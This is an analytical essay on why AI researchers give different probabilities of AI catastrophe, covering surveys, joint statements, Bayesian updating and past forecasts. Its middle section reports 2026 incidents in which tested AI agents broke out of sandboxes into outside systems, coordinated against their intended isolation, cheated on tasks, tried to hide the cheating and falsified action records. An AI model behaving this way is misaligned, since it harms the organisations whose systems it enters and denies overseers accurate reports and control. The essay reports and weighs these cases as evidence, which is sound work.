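A low response rate weakens all of these comparisons. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the 2024 survey, and 1,489 people answered a version of the extinction question. People worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience gave a mean of 50.5 percent to a similar question before the discussion began, which shows how much the result depends on who is in the sample. Even if everyone who was invited but didn't answer would have said zero, the mean would still be 1.4 percent. The survey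 may also be biased in the other direction, because frontier companies publish less than they used to and their researchers are probably underrepresented.

The field's priorities seem closer to Li's. When asked about the next 30 years, 83 percent of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, 77 percent about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46 percent about powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a separate study in which only 3 percent of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern. Researchers can give catastrophe a 10 percent chance and still worry more about other problems.

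### Statements without a number

Scientists who disagree about the probability of catastrophe have still signed a joint statement about the risk. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* called for making the reduction of that risk "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Krueger had proposed keeping it to one sentence so that more people could agree to it. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Barto, Aaronson and Sutskever, as well as David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Ian Goodfellow, who invented a widely used method for generating images.

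LeCun didn't sign, and answered on Twitter that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it doesn't exist yet. Ng named pandemics and climate change among the real dangers and expected AI to help with them.

Signatories agreed that the risk is large enough to deserve priority, but not on how large it is, when the danger would come, what would cause it or what governments should do. Hendrycks, whose estimate is above 80 percent, and Vardi, whose estimate is below 1 percent, both signed the statement. A signature is therefore poor evidence that a researcher's estimate is high. Not signing is also poor evidence of a low estimate, because a researcher may have declined out of objection to the attention that extinction was getting.

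In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, went further with a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Hinton, Bengio and Russell also signed it. The condition about public support is unrelated to extinction, so someone could sign because they think people deserve a say in whether machines replace them. Someone who puts the risk at 50 percent could refuse to sign because they expect a ban to leave the technology to whoever ignores it.

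The field is far from the consensus that the statement requires, since a quarter of the researchers in the 2024 survey put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 25 percent or more. Researchers are also divided on whether AI progress should slow down. When the same survey asked which pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose faster progress, 34 percent slower progress and 29 percent the current pace.

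In September 2026 Hinton, Bengio and others published a joint paper on an intelligence explosion, the runaway self-improvement behind the hard takeoff that LeCun rules out. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. Whether self-improvement keeps accelerating depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. If the first doubling of AI's ability takes 12 months and each later one takes 70 percent as long as the one before, an infinite series of doublings would take only 40 months, though in practice some physical limit would end the process first. If each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last, progress slows even though machines do all the research.

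François Chollet, who created the deep learning software Keras, defended the second possibility in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He pointed out that science already improves its own tools, but has needed exponentially more people and money to advance at a roughly steady rate. His example involves human researchers, who take decades to train, whereas companies can make as many copies of an AI researcher as their chips can run. But the copies also need experiments, which may not get faster.

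Co-authoring a paper commits researchers to more than signing a one-sentence statement does, but co-authors can still agree that an intelligence explosion deserves preparation while giving it very different odds. A poll by the news site Cybernews suggests that many of their colleagues take the danger seriously. Cybernews questioned 103 AI authors in October 2026, and 30 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, while 8 percent found it not at all plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The sample is so small that the 30 percent could easily be off by nine points in either direction, even if Cybernews had picked respondents at random.

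## How the scientists read the AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their own agents had reached other organizations' systems during tests, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported unauthorized actions in its own trials. Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Marcus mostly agree about what happened, and each saw it as support for what he already believed.

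### Hinton and Bengio: a warning come true

Hinton gave his first reaction at a conference in Las Vegas on 5 August. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) reports that Hinton found the incidents "somewhat scary" and expects AI systems to develop more complex intentions and become better able to escape control as they get smarter. He doesn't believe people can keep control of such systems simply by outthinking them. He also expects "nasty" cyberattacks, because an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to stop every attack.

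By October, Hinton was citing the break-in in reply to people who had dismissed his warnings. According to Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026), he told the Guardian that agents going rogue and learning to communicate with one another had been considered pure fantasy a few years earlier, and that all of it had now happened. Some agents had written exclamations such as "oh my God", but Hinton said that they didn't literally mean it and were copying the words people use.

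His argument is good against anyone who was calm only because the danger sounded like a film plot. It is less useful for predicting what happens next, because one science fiction plot coming true doesn't make the others likely. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, still puts extinction by AI "right up there with aliens might land tomorrow" in Mounk's interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*. He is calm even though he thinks AI may already have reached something like general intelligence.

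Hinton has also compared the break-in with different nuclear accidents. On 16 September, after meeting with members of Congress, he called it a small Chernobyl, according to OKDIARIO's *Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel de Física y padrino de la IA (78 años)*. In the later Guardian interview he likened it to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and forecast a "Chernobyl" for this year or next, as Portfolio's *Vérfagyasztó figyelmeztetés a Nobel-díjas tudóstól* (2026) reports. By that he means something like an AI attack that causes a major blackout or stops the financial system for a week. He thinks the world could recover from this and that it would make people pay attention, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Apagão elétrico e colapso financeiro*.

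Three Mile Island is the better comparison for harm, which was small in both cases, but a worse one for the cause. Its containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside, whereas OpenAI's test environment didn't contain its agents.

Bengio drew a narrower lesson, that autonomous action is the central threat. In his September interview with AFP, he warned of agents able to get through security barriers "and enter any company", according to The Straits Times. He said that people like him had expected this for a long time. He wants international controls similar to those on nuclear weapons, because competing companies and countries have reasons to neglect safety. Bengio was describing where the trend leads, since getting into one company doesn't show that agents could enter any company. His concern applies whatever the agents were trying to do, because an agent could shut down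 a bank while trying to pass a test.

### LeCun and Marcus: cheating on a test

LeCun has "zero concerns" about the incidents. Forlini reports that he calls them "totally preventable" and blames badly designed test environments, which fits his wider view that safety is a matter of competent engineering. The facts partly support him. According to IBTimes UK's *'We Can't Outthink Them'*, an outside partner mistakenly exposed live systems to Anthropic's test, and Meta's test was also set up wrongly.

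But three of the richest companies in the world did not prevent incidents that careful people could have prevented. LeCun told Forlini that many AI laboratories lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. That week, an OpenAI safety researcher had named the same weakness as one of the main reasons AI may do great harm. If LeCun is right about the laboratories, his prediction that engineers will not build unsafe systems looks weaker, unless people who understand security replace those who don't. He could answer that a leaky test environment is easy to fix and that the companies have now been warned.

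The cybersecurity specialist Alan Woodward also rejected the word "rogue". "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said in Stokel-Walker (2026), *What OpenAI’s rogue agent really did in the Hugging Face hack*. Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who helped popularize the term "artificial general intelligence", told CNN that the models were amoral and didn't know they were cheating.

In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, written soon after OpenAI's first disclosure, Marcus took small comfort in the fact that the system hadn't developed its own goal or motive and was "just trying to cheat on a test". OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards its products normally have, so the test was closer to a worst case than to ordinary use. Even so, he called the break-in a wake-up call, because every safeguard built so far has had holes and nobody can guarantee that future models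 won't do the same. He wants the industry to slow down or pause, but expects that only if the law makes companies pay for the harm they cause.

Marcus and Hinton describe the agents' behavior in nearly the same way, as a means to a goal that came from people. Marcus finds this reassuring, but Hinton can't, because his theory of subgoals holds that an AI system can try to get past its limits without any motive of its own, as long as it has a task and a reason to think that doing so will help.

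### Bayes' rule

By Bayes' rule, which came up earlier with an imaginary AI incident, evidence should change a probability by multiplying its odds:

new odds = old odds × *K*,

where *K* is the chance of seeing the evidence if catastrophe is coming, divided by the chance of seeing it if catastrophe is not coming. Someone might think that there was a 90 percent chance of incidents like these by 2026 in a world heading for catastrophe, and a 30 percent chance in a world that will be fine. *K* is then 90/30, or 3.

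Suppose two people both accept that figure. One starts at 10 percent and, as in the earlier example, moves to 25 percent. The other starts at 0.1 percent, or odds of 1 to 999, and moves to odds of 3 to 999, which is 0.3 percent.

The first person's figure used to be 100 times the second's and is now about 83 times as high, but the difference between them has grown from about 10 percentage points to about 25.

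More evidence of the same strength would eventually bring their estimates together, but slowly. After four such pieces of news, the doubter would be at 7.5 percent. After five, the doubter would be at nearly 20 percent and the worried person at 96 percent. This assumes the pieces are independent, but the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta came within weeks of one another and involved similar models in similar tests. Anyone who had read the first had reason to expect the others whether or not catastrophe is coming, so the second and third should be given a much smaller *K*.

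An event can't change people's estimates much if they were already nearly sure it would happen. If Bengio had been 95 percent certain that something like the break-in would happen, it could have raised a 10 percent estimate to 10.5 percent at most. That may be one reason why the break-in hasn't visibly raised Hinton's public figure, which news reports in October still gave as 10 to 20 percent. The people who should have changed their estimates most are those who thought such an event practically impossible.

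### When people also disagree about the evidence

So far the two people have agreed that *K* is 3, but the scientists' comments suggest that the scientists would choose very different values. LeCun's reading implies a *K* close to 1. If careless companies build insecure test environments, agents will escape whether the future is good or bad, so an escape is almost no evidence for either.

*K* could even be below 1. Brooks expected merely grumpy machines to come before hostile ones and give people practice. On that view, visible trouble with weak systems is a good sign, and the danger is that nothing will seem wrong until it is too late. Someone who put the chance of visible incidents at 40 percent in a world heading for catastrophe and 60 percent in a safe one would have a *K* of 2/3.

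| *K* | Someone who began at 10% | Someone who began at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 25% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 2/3 | 6.9% | 0.07% |

If the worried person uses 5 and the doubter uses 1, their figures end up at 36 percent and 0.1 percent. The worried person's figure was 100 times the doubter's before the incidents and is now about 360 times as high, even though both followed the rule.

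People can also misuse the rule without noticing. To find *K*, Hinton has to imagine a world in which AI turns out well and estimate how often agents would break out of tests there. He would count his old opinion twice if he called the incidents strong evidence because he already expects disaster, and LeCun would do the same if he called them weak evidence because he already believes AI is safe.

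A dramatic event can also change the risk itself. Suppose Hinton's "Chernobyl" happens, and someone who had put the probability of catastrophe at 10 percent thinks such an event is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. That evidence alone should raise their estimate to 25 percent. If the event also frightens governments into measures that halve the risk, the estimate should end up at about 12.5 percent. Hinton supports a plan for compulsory testing and independent evaluation of the most advanced models. According to Portfolio, the president of Finland and 32 other countries have backed the plan.

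### Capability, containment and goals

The value of *K* should depend on the details, and the most useful ones come from the reports published in late August. OpenAI published its own report, and researchers from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at the company conducting an independent investigation. They found that roughly 700 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, coordinated to do what none of them could have done alone, according to InfoQ's summary, *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

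That is strong evidence of a capability and of weak containment. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* reports that the agents' unauthorized activity began in May and was discovered more than two months later, largely by accident. Marcus points out, though, that Hugging Face's own security team did notice the July break-in. LeCun's case relies on people noticing trouble while it is small. Here they eventually noticed it, and the harm was much less than it might have been, but detection was not reliable.

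It is harder to say how often agents misbehave. AISI ran its test 122 times with seven models, and agents took unauthorized actions on the internet in ten runs, or about 8 percent, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nikt nie wie, co się wydarzy*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. One model can therefore raise the average above the rate for most models, and the test's rate doesn't carry over to office work.

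The evidence about goals is the most disputed. Social Europe's commentary supports Marcus on the main point and concludes that the agents were pursuing an assigned goal and had none of their own. Between 30 and 40 percent of the test tasks were impossible as instructed. The agents found answers by breaking the rules, then acted as if a scorer would read their working and mark them down. They broke into Hugging Face to find out how this scorer judged them and to hide the cheating. No such scorer existed, and their answers would have earned full marks anyway.

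This account doesn't fit LeCun's claim that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do". They tried to hide what they had done, and METR found falsified actions in 7 percent of the records, according to OKDIARIO. Goertzel said that the models didn't know they were cheating, but he was speaking three weeks before these findings appeared. The agents pursued what the test seemed to reward, which the instructions didn't allow. Bengio's explanation, that training instils goals nobody chose, fits this better.

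Social Europe also reports that OpenAI cleaned the systems between the training phase and the later test, and that the agents rebuilt their way of working together from scratch because training had rewarded it. So a habit of coordinating and cheating lasted from one setting to the next, but that is different from a lasting goal such as staying in operation or gaining power.

Two details bear on whether the agents had goals of that kind. Some ended their own runs to produce information for the others. This is only limited evidence against a strong drive to survive, because an agent loses little when one run ends and identical copies carry on, as Hinton's idea of immortal computation implies. A minority also declined to join the attack, calling it unethical and outside their task. Social Europe defines agency as the ability to originate goals, and proposes testing for it by whether an agent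 can refuse a task because of its own values. The minority came close to passing this test, but the plan they refused came from other agents, and they kept to the task people had set.

Whether the agents have real agency matters a great deal for deciding who is to blame, and Social Europe is right to hold the people in charge responsible. It matters much less for how dangerous such systems are, since a virus can kill millions without having any intentions.

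The estimate depends on whether the incidents are taken as evidence about containment or about goals. The invented chain used earlier to test the sceptics' doubts combined a 90 percent chance of superintelligence this century, a 20 percent chance that it turns against human wishes and a 50 percent chance that people then fail to stop it, which gave a 9 percent risk of losing control. Someone who learns from the incidents only that containment is poor might raise the chance of failing to stop it to 70 percent, and the risk to 12.6 percent. If the only lesson is that AI systems acquire unwanted goals, the chance that it turns against human wishes might rise to 40 percent, and the risk to 18 percent. These changes multiply the odds of losing control by a *K* of about 1.5 and 2.2. Only someone who draws both lessons, and so reaches a risk of 25 percent, gets a *K* above 3.

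The July break-in supports the first lesson much better than the second, because a test with impossible tasks gives agents an unusually strong reason to cheat. Researchers could learn more about goals by giving similar agents tasks they can finish honestly. If those agents still coordinated in secret when doing so didn't raise their scores, Marcus's explanation would not account for it.

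## How the scientists' earlier predictions turned out

Hinton's 10 percent and Marcus's 3 percent estimates cannot be checked yet, but some of their other forecasts about AI can. Checking those also tests Jensen Huang's complaint that all of Hinton's predictions have been wrong.

### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He added that "it might be ten years", which Data Skeptic quotes but later articles often omit. That put his deadline at 2021, or possibly 2026.

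The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage with Hinton objected, including Sutton and Bengio. Gans distinguishes Hinton's prediction that machines would read scans better than people from his advice to stop training radiologists, which depended on many things outside his expertise.

The advice was bad. Gans cites figures from the writer Deena Mousa showing that American training programs offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025, vacancy rates were at an all-time high, and radiologists earned $520,000 on average, over 48 percent more than in 2015. The American College of Radiology expects the workforce to keep growing through 2055, according to OODA Loop's *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time on diagnosis and the rest on supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. Insurers also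 hesitate to cover a program that could repeat one mistake on many patients.

Hinton's prediction about radiologists came closer to coming true, but it missed the five-year deadline and, judging by Gans's 2025 account, will probably miss the ten-year one. Most AI programs for radiology look for one finding in one type of image, such as nodules in a chest scan, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*.

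Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists was wrong about more than timing. He now says AI is making them "a whole lot more efficient", according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. A tool that makes specialists more useful can raise demand for them, which is a different outcome from the one he forecast.

Huang's "all" still goes too far. Hinton worked on neural networks for decades while much of the field ignored them, and they turned out to work. In November 2020 he said that deep learning was "going to be able to do everything". Marcus quoted this as an example of hype in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). The prediction hasn't come true yet, but it looks a good deal more plausible than it did in 2022.

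### What AI can do in late 2026

Three tests give an idea of how far AI has come. FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research institute Epoch AI, is a set of research-level mathematics problems. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests AI systems in unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person.

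| Test | Earlier best result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
| METR's task length | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, released 2023) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, 2026) |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved both September results. The Chinese news site QbitAI reports the mathematics score. That score is for a corrected set of problems, so the two percentages aren't exactly comparable. The ARC Prize Foundation also got 99.9 percent from Astra with software that uses OpenAI's methods of managing the model's context. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

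Computers can check the answers in most of these tests, and companies can train models most easily on such tasks. The results are therefore weaker evidence about work that nobody can grade quickly, such as running a hospital department.

### LeCun and the object on the table

In an interview recorded in late 2021 for Lex Fridman's podcast, LeCun argued that training a machine on text alone could not make it intelligent. He gave the example of an object on a table, which moves when you push the table. He believed that no text explained this, so a language model would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000".

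GPT-4 could answer such questions when OpenAI released it in March 2023. OpenAI said that the vast majority of its training data ended in September 2021, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have learned the answer from people discussing the podcast. LeCun's forecast was wrong, although GPT-4 is a slightly imperfect test of learning from text alone because it could also take in images. He assumed that a model can learn a fact only if somebody has written it down. Thousands of sentences about spilled drinks, moving vans and tablecloth tricks indirectly describe how objects on tables behave, and a model that predicts all of them well has learned some of that behavior.

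His later claims are narrower. In May 2024 he told the Financial Times that language models "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term", according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Chief Says Large Language Models Will Not Reach Human Intelligence*. This now looks wrong, because language models have since solved research-level mathematics problems, which counts as reasoning by most definitions. He could answer that he meant reasoning with a model of the physical world, but his claim covered "any reasonable definition".

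Yann LeCun's predictions about physical skills have held up better. In 2023 he said that chatbots like ChatGPT couldn't learn to load a dishwasher (Business Insider, *Chatbots like ChatGPT aren't as smart as dogs or cats yet*, 2023). A year later, he said that models could pass the bar exam but couldn't learn to drive or clear a table as people do (interview excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*). Robot makers have since filmed robots loading dishwashers. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), calls such displays "humanoid theater", with film sets standing in for homes, wide walkways and no people around.

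LeCun also supports his view with a calculation, which he explained to Gamble in *AI for the Real World*. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If each eye has a million nerve fibers and each carries a byte per second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. But a blind child receives none of those bytes and still learns that things on a table move with it, so the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much someone knows about the physical world.

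### Marcus's wall

LeCun was once more hopeful about language models. In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, Marcus complains that LeCun used to accuse him of fighting a rearguard battle against them but now makes the same points Marcus made in 2019.

Marcus made his own best-known forecast in "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", a Nautilus essay of 10 March 2022. The text was more cautious than the title. He wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning", where scaling means using bigger networks and more data. As evidence of how little the models understood, he described a test in which GPT-3 was given a story about a thirsty person who had poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story with "drink it. You are now dead." He also cited a contest at the dungeon game NetHack, in which a program based on symbols and rules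 beat the best deep learning entries by 3 to 1.

ChatGPT came out less than nine months after Gary Marcus's March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Models have since improved enormously at reasoning and common sense, where Marcus thought scaling was starting to falter. He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence. It did argue that, but it also suggested that returns were already diminishing, which was wrong or at least very premature. Marcus had already written in January 2018 that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", and said that he had anticipated this since 2012 (Marcus, in *Deep Learning*). Because his warnings gave no date and didn't list things AI would never do, they could always come true later.

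Marcus has a partial defense, because companies got this far by combining scaling with reinforcement learning and by letting models run programs and check proofs with conventional software. That is close to the mixture of neural networks and symbols he recommended in the essay.

Other people can score Marcus's dated lists more easily. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet on five things AI wouldn't manage by the end of 2029, including following the plot of a film, cooking competently in any kitchen, and turning any mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. AI now looks close to converting the proofs but not to cooking in any kitchen. In a later bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, Marcus wins if AI can do fewer than eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. For 2025 he predicted that nobody would build artificial general intelligence and that AI agents would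 be unreliable except perhaps in very narrow uses. Both forecasts were about right, although the narrow uses turned out to include programming, which is a very large field.

### Sutton's "Bitter Lesson"

Sutton drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the history of AI. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he wrote that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers kept building their own knowledge of chess, Go or speech into their programs, and simpler programs that used more computing power kept outperforming those programs. LeCun similarly told Fridman that speech recognition engineers spent decades working out how to prepare the sound for the computer, and that a single network now turns the raw recording into letters.

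Sutton doesn't treat his essay as a prediction of the success of large language models, though many people who build them do. In his 2025 interview with Patel, he said that these models use a lot of computing power but also a lot of human knowledge, in the form of text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

Sutton's view that language models are a dead end is consistent with the essay, since text is another way for people to put their knowledge into a machine. But he gave no date by which the models will have failed, so his prediction can't be scored. So far, companies have added trial-and-error learning to language models instead of replacing them, which supports his emphasis on learning from experience more than his view that the models are a dead end.

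### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks keeps the most systematic record. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) concludes that they "held up pretty well", though he was a little too optimistic overall. One prediction was that driverless taxis would serve 50 large American cities no earlier than 2028. Waymo, the leading company, served five in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to expand fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong.

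His record is good, partly because of how he phrases his predictions. A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2028, in 2060 or never. He has done worse when he also gave a latest date. For example, he expected suborbital tourist flights more than once a week by 2026, and they aren't happening.

His grading of AI is also generous. In 2018 he predicted that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as that next big thing, though he admits he had no idea it would be them. But these models are themselves a form of deep learning, so a stricter judge would say the prediction is still open. He also expected the popular press to be running stories by 2020 that the era of deep learning was over. The era had not ended by then, whether or not such stories ran.

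### Sceptics, enthusiasts and the speed of change

These cases suggest that sceptics declare the limits of AI too early, as in LeCun's prediction about the table, Marcus's claim that deep learning was hitting a wall and Brooks's prediction about the end of deep learning. Enthusiasts seem to expect its effects too early, as Hinton did with radiologists. Brooks attributes such mistakes to people wrongly assuming that new research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change all move at the same speed.

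Sutton, an AI enthusiast, expected computers to beat the best Go players about nine years later than they did. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016. Until about 2023, Hinton and Bengio thought AI smarter than people was probably decades away.

Use of a new technology can also grow quickly. LeCun told an interviewer for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences that within 18 months of the first papers on deep learning for speech, almost every mobile speech recognition system used a neural network. Brooks, who usually expects delays, didn't foresee that SpaceX's Falcon 9 would go from 46 launches to 582 in eight years.

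The accuracy of these forecasts depended more on the kind of change predicted than on the forecaster's camp. Software spreads fast when it replaces other software inside a product people already have. Change in radiology also depended on hospitals, regulators and insurers. These are only a few forecasts by five people, and they are not a fair sample. People still quote the ones about radiologists and the table because they failed.

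### What the record implies for catastrophe

A forecaster's record of predicting AI capabilities mostly bears on one step in the chain used earlier, the chance that superintelligence arrives. Someone who puts that chance at 30 percent this century and keeps the chain's other figures gets a 3 percent risk of losing control. If they raise the first figure to 90 percent because they have underestimated AI for years, their risk estimate rises to 9 percent. But someone who already said 90 percent can raise their risk estimate to 10 percent at most by revising that figure.

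This limits what we can learn from LeCun's mistake about the table. He already expected machines to overtake people eventually, so his low estimate depends on what he thinks will happen after that, and those forecasts are much harder to score.

Hinton's mistake about radiologists also bears on Krueger and Duvenaud's scenario of gradual disempowerment. He misjudged how institutions would respond to a new technology, and their scenario depends on that response. Radiology is a reason to think that gradual disempowerment could take longer than the technology alone would suggest. It is weaker evidence against Hinton's own fear of a takeover, since an AI acting against people's wishes would not need a regulator's approval.

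### Specialists and trained forecasters

Tetlock's Forecasting Research Institute tested many more people in a 2022 tournament, which collected forecasts from specialists and from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. By Bayes' rule, that result favors the specialists by a factor of 3.7 (8.6/2.3), although both groups had thought it unlikely.

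The specialists were also less wrong than the superforecasters about several other AI tests, but the institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups across all the questions that had come due by 2025. In 2026 it said the median expert still seemed to be substantially underestimating AI progress. A specialist's forecast of what AI will soon be able to do therefore deserves somewhat more weight than a superforecaster's, and both are more likely to be too low than too high.

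The specialists were also more worried. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, compared with 0.38 percent for the superforecasters. The specialists' better understanding of AI progress does not necessarily mean they were right to worry more. When the institute compared individual participants, those who had been more accurate on the short-term questions were not clearly more or less worried about the long-term risks than the others.

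## Why scientists with similar expertise give such different numbers

Accuracy on short-term questions doesn't predict how worried people are about AI, so their disagreement must have other causes. One is that a probability of catastrophe is usually the product of several estimates, so people who differ moderately on each one can end up very far apart.

### How modest differences multiply

The earlier example of Bengio's chain used 80 percent for the feasibility of superhuman AI, 50 percent for misuse, 30 percent for misalignment and 70 percent for the defences holding, which gave a risk of about 16 percent. Now suppose a sceptic puts these at 30, 50, 5 and 99 percent. The chance of misuse or misalignment is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.95, or 52.5 percent, and the risk is 0.3 × 0.525 × 0.01, or about 0.16 percent.

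| Step | Earlier example | Sceptic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI is feasible and affordable | 80% | 30% | 2.7 |
| Misuse or misalignment happens | 65% | 52.5% | 1.2 |
| Defences fail | 30% | 1% | 30 |
| **Risk** | **15.6%** | **0.16%** | **99** |

The sceptic thinks misuse is as likely as not, and differs from the other person mainly in trusting the defences more. Accepting the other person's figure for feasibility would raise his risk estimate only to 0.42 percent, while accepting their figure for the defences would raise it to 4.7 percent. Arguing about AI timelines would therefore do little to bring their estimates closer.

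Even the disagreement about defences may come from a small difference in how reliable scientists think they are. Defences that stop each attempt 99.64 percent of the time have a 70 percent chance of stopping all of a hundred independent attempts, and that chance rises to 99 percent if they stop each attempt 99.99 percent of the time. Nobody can measure the reliability of defences against a superhuman AI that precisely.

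The two overall estimates differ by a factor of only 1.2 because both people expect so much deliberate misuse, even though the sceptic thinks misalignment is six times less likely. For misaligned AI alone, the risks are 7.2 percent and 0.015 percent, which differ by a factor of 480. Hinton and LeCun mostly argue about this narrower danger, so it isn't surprising that they give very different numbers.

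*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also multiplies four factors, and finds values for them that reproduce the figures attributed to well-known experts, from 0 percent for LeCun to almost 100 percent for Yudkowsky. These values show one way to reach each number, but not how the expert reached it. For example, a result of 0 percent requires at least one factor to be exactly zero, and LeCun doesn't claim that any of them is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom), so finding out which factors people disagree about requires asking them.

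### Eight weeks of discussion

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an eight-week project with 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger of AI (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The eleven concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and by other people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

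Everybody forecast the same event, an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which people lived comfortably under AI rule would not have counted.

The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25 percent to 20 percent. The ratio between them therefore fell from 250 to about 170. Not all of this narrowing came from the two sides persuading each other. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

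This result rules out several easy explanations. The participants shared a definition and a deadline, so they weren't answering different questions as Alice and Bob were. They had also spent far longer on the question than most people who state a p(doom), and Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

Disagreement about the near future didn't explain much either. The researchers looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if the answer was yes, and the concerned group less worried if it was no. But the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7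 to 21.5 percentage points.

To show how informative the better questions were, they describe a sceptic who starts at 1 percent and gives a yes a one-in-five chance. The sceptic would move to 3.4 percent after a yes and 0.4 percent after a no. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 resembles the METR question, though agents that get out of a badly sealed test have not shown that they can copy themselves and resist shutdown. If sceptics took it as a partial yes, a rise like the one from 1 to 3.4 percent is about the most one should expect.

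The groups gave similar answers to a question that public debates often dwell on, whether AI will outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The median sceptic put the chance at 90 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 88 percent. Almost all of the gap between their risk estimates must therefore come from what they expect to happen afterward. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in every relevant domain, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond.

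The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as the loss of half the population or widespread misery, the median probabilities were 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the sceptics.

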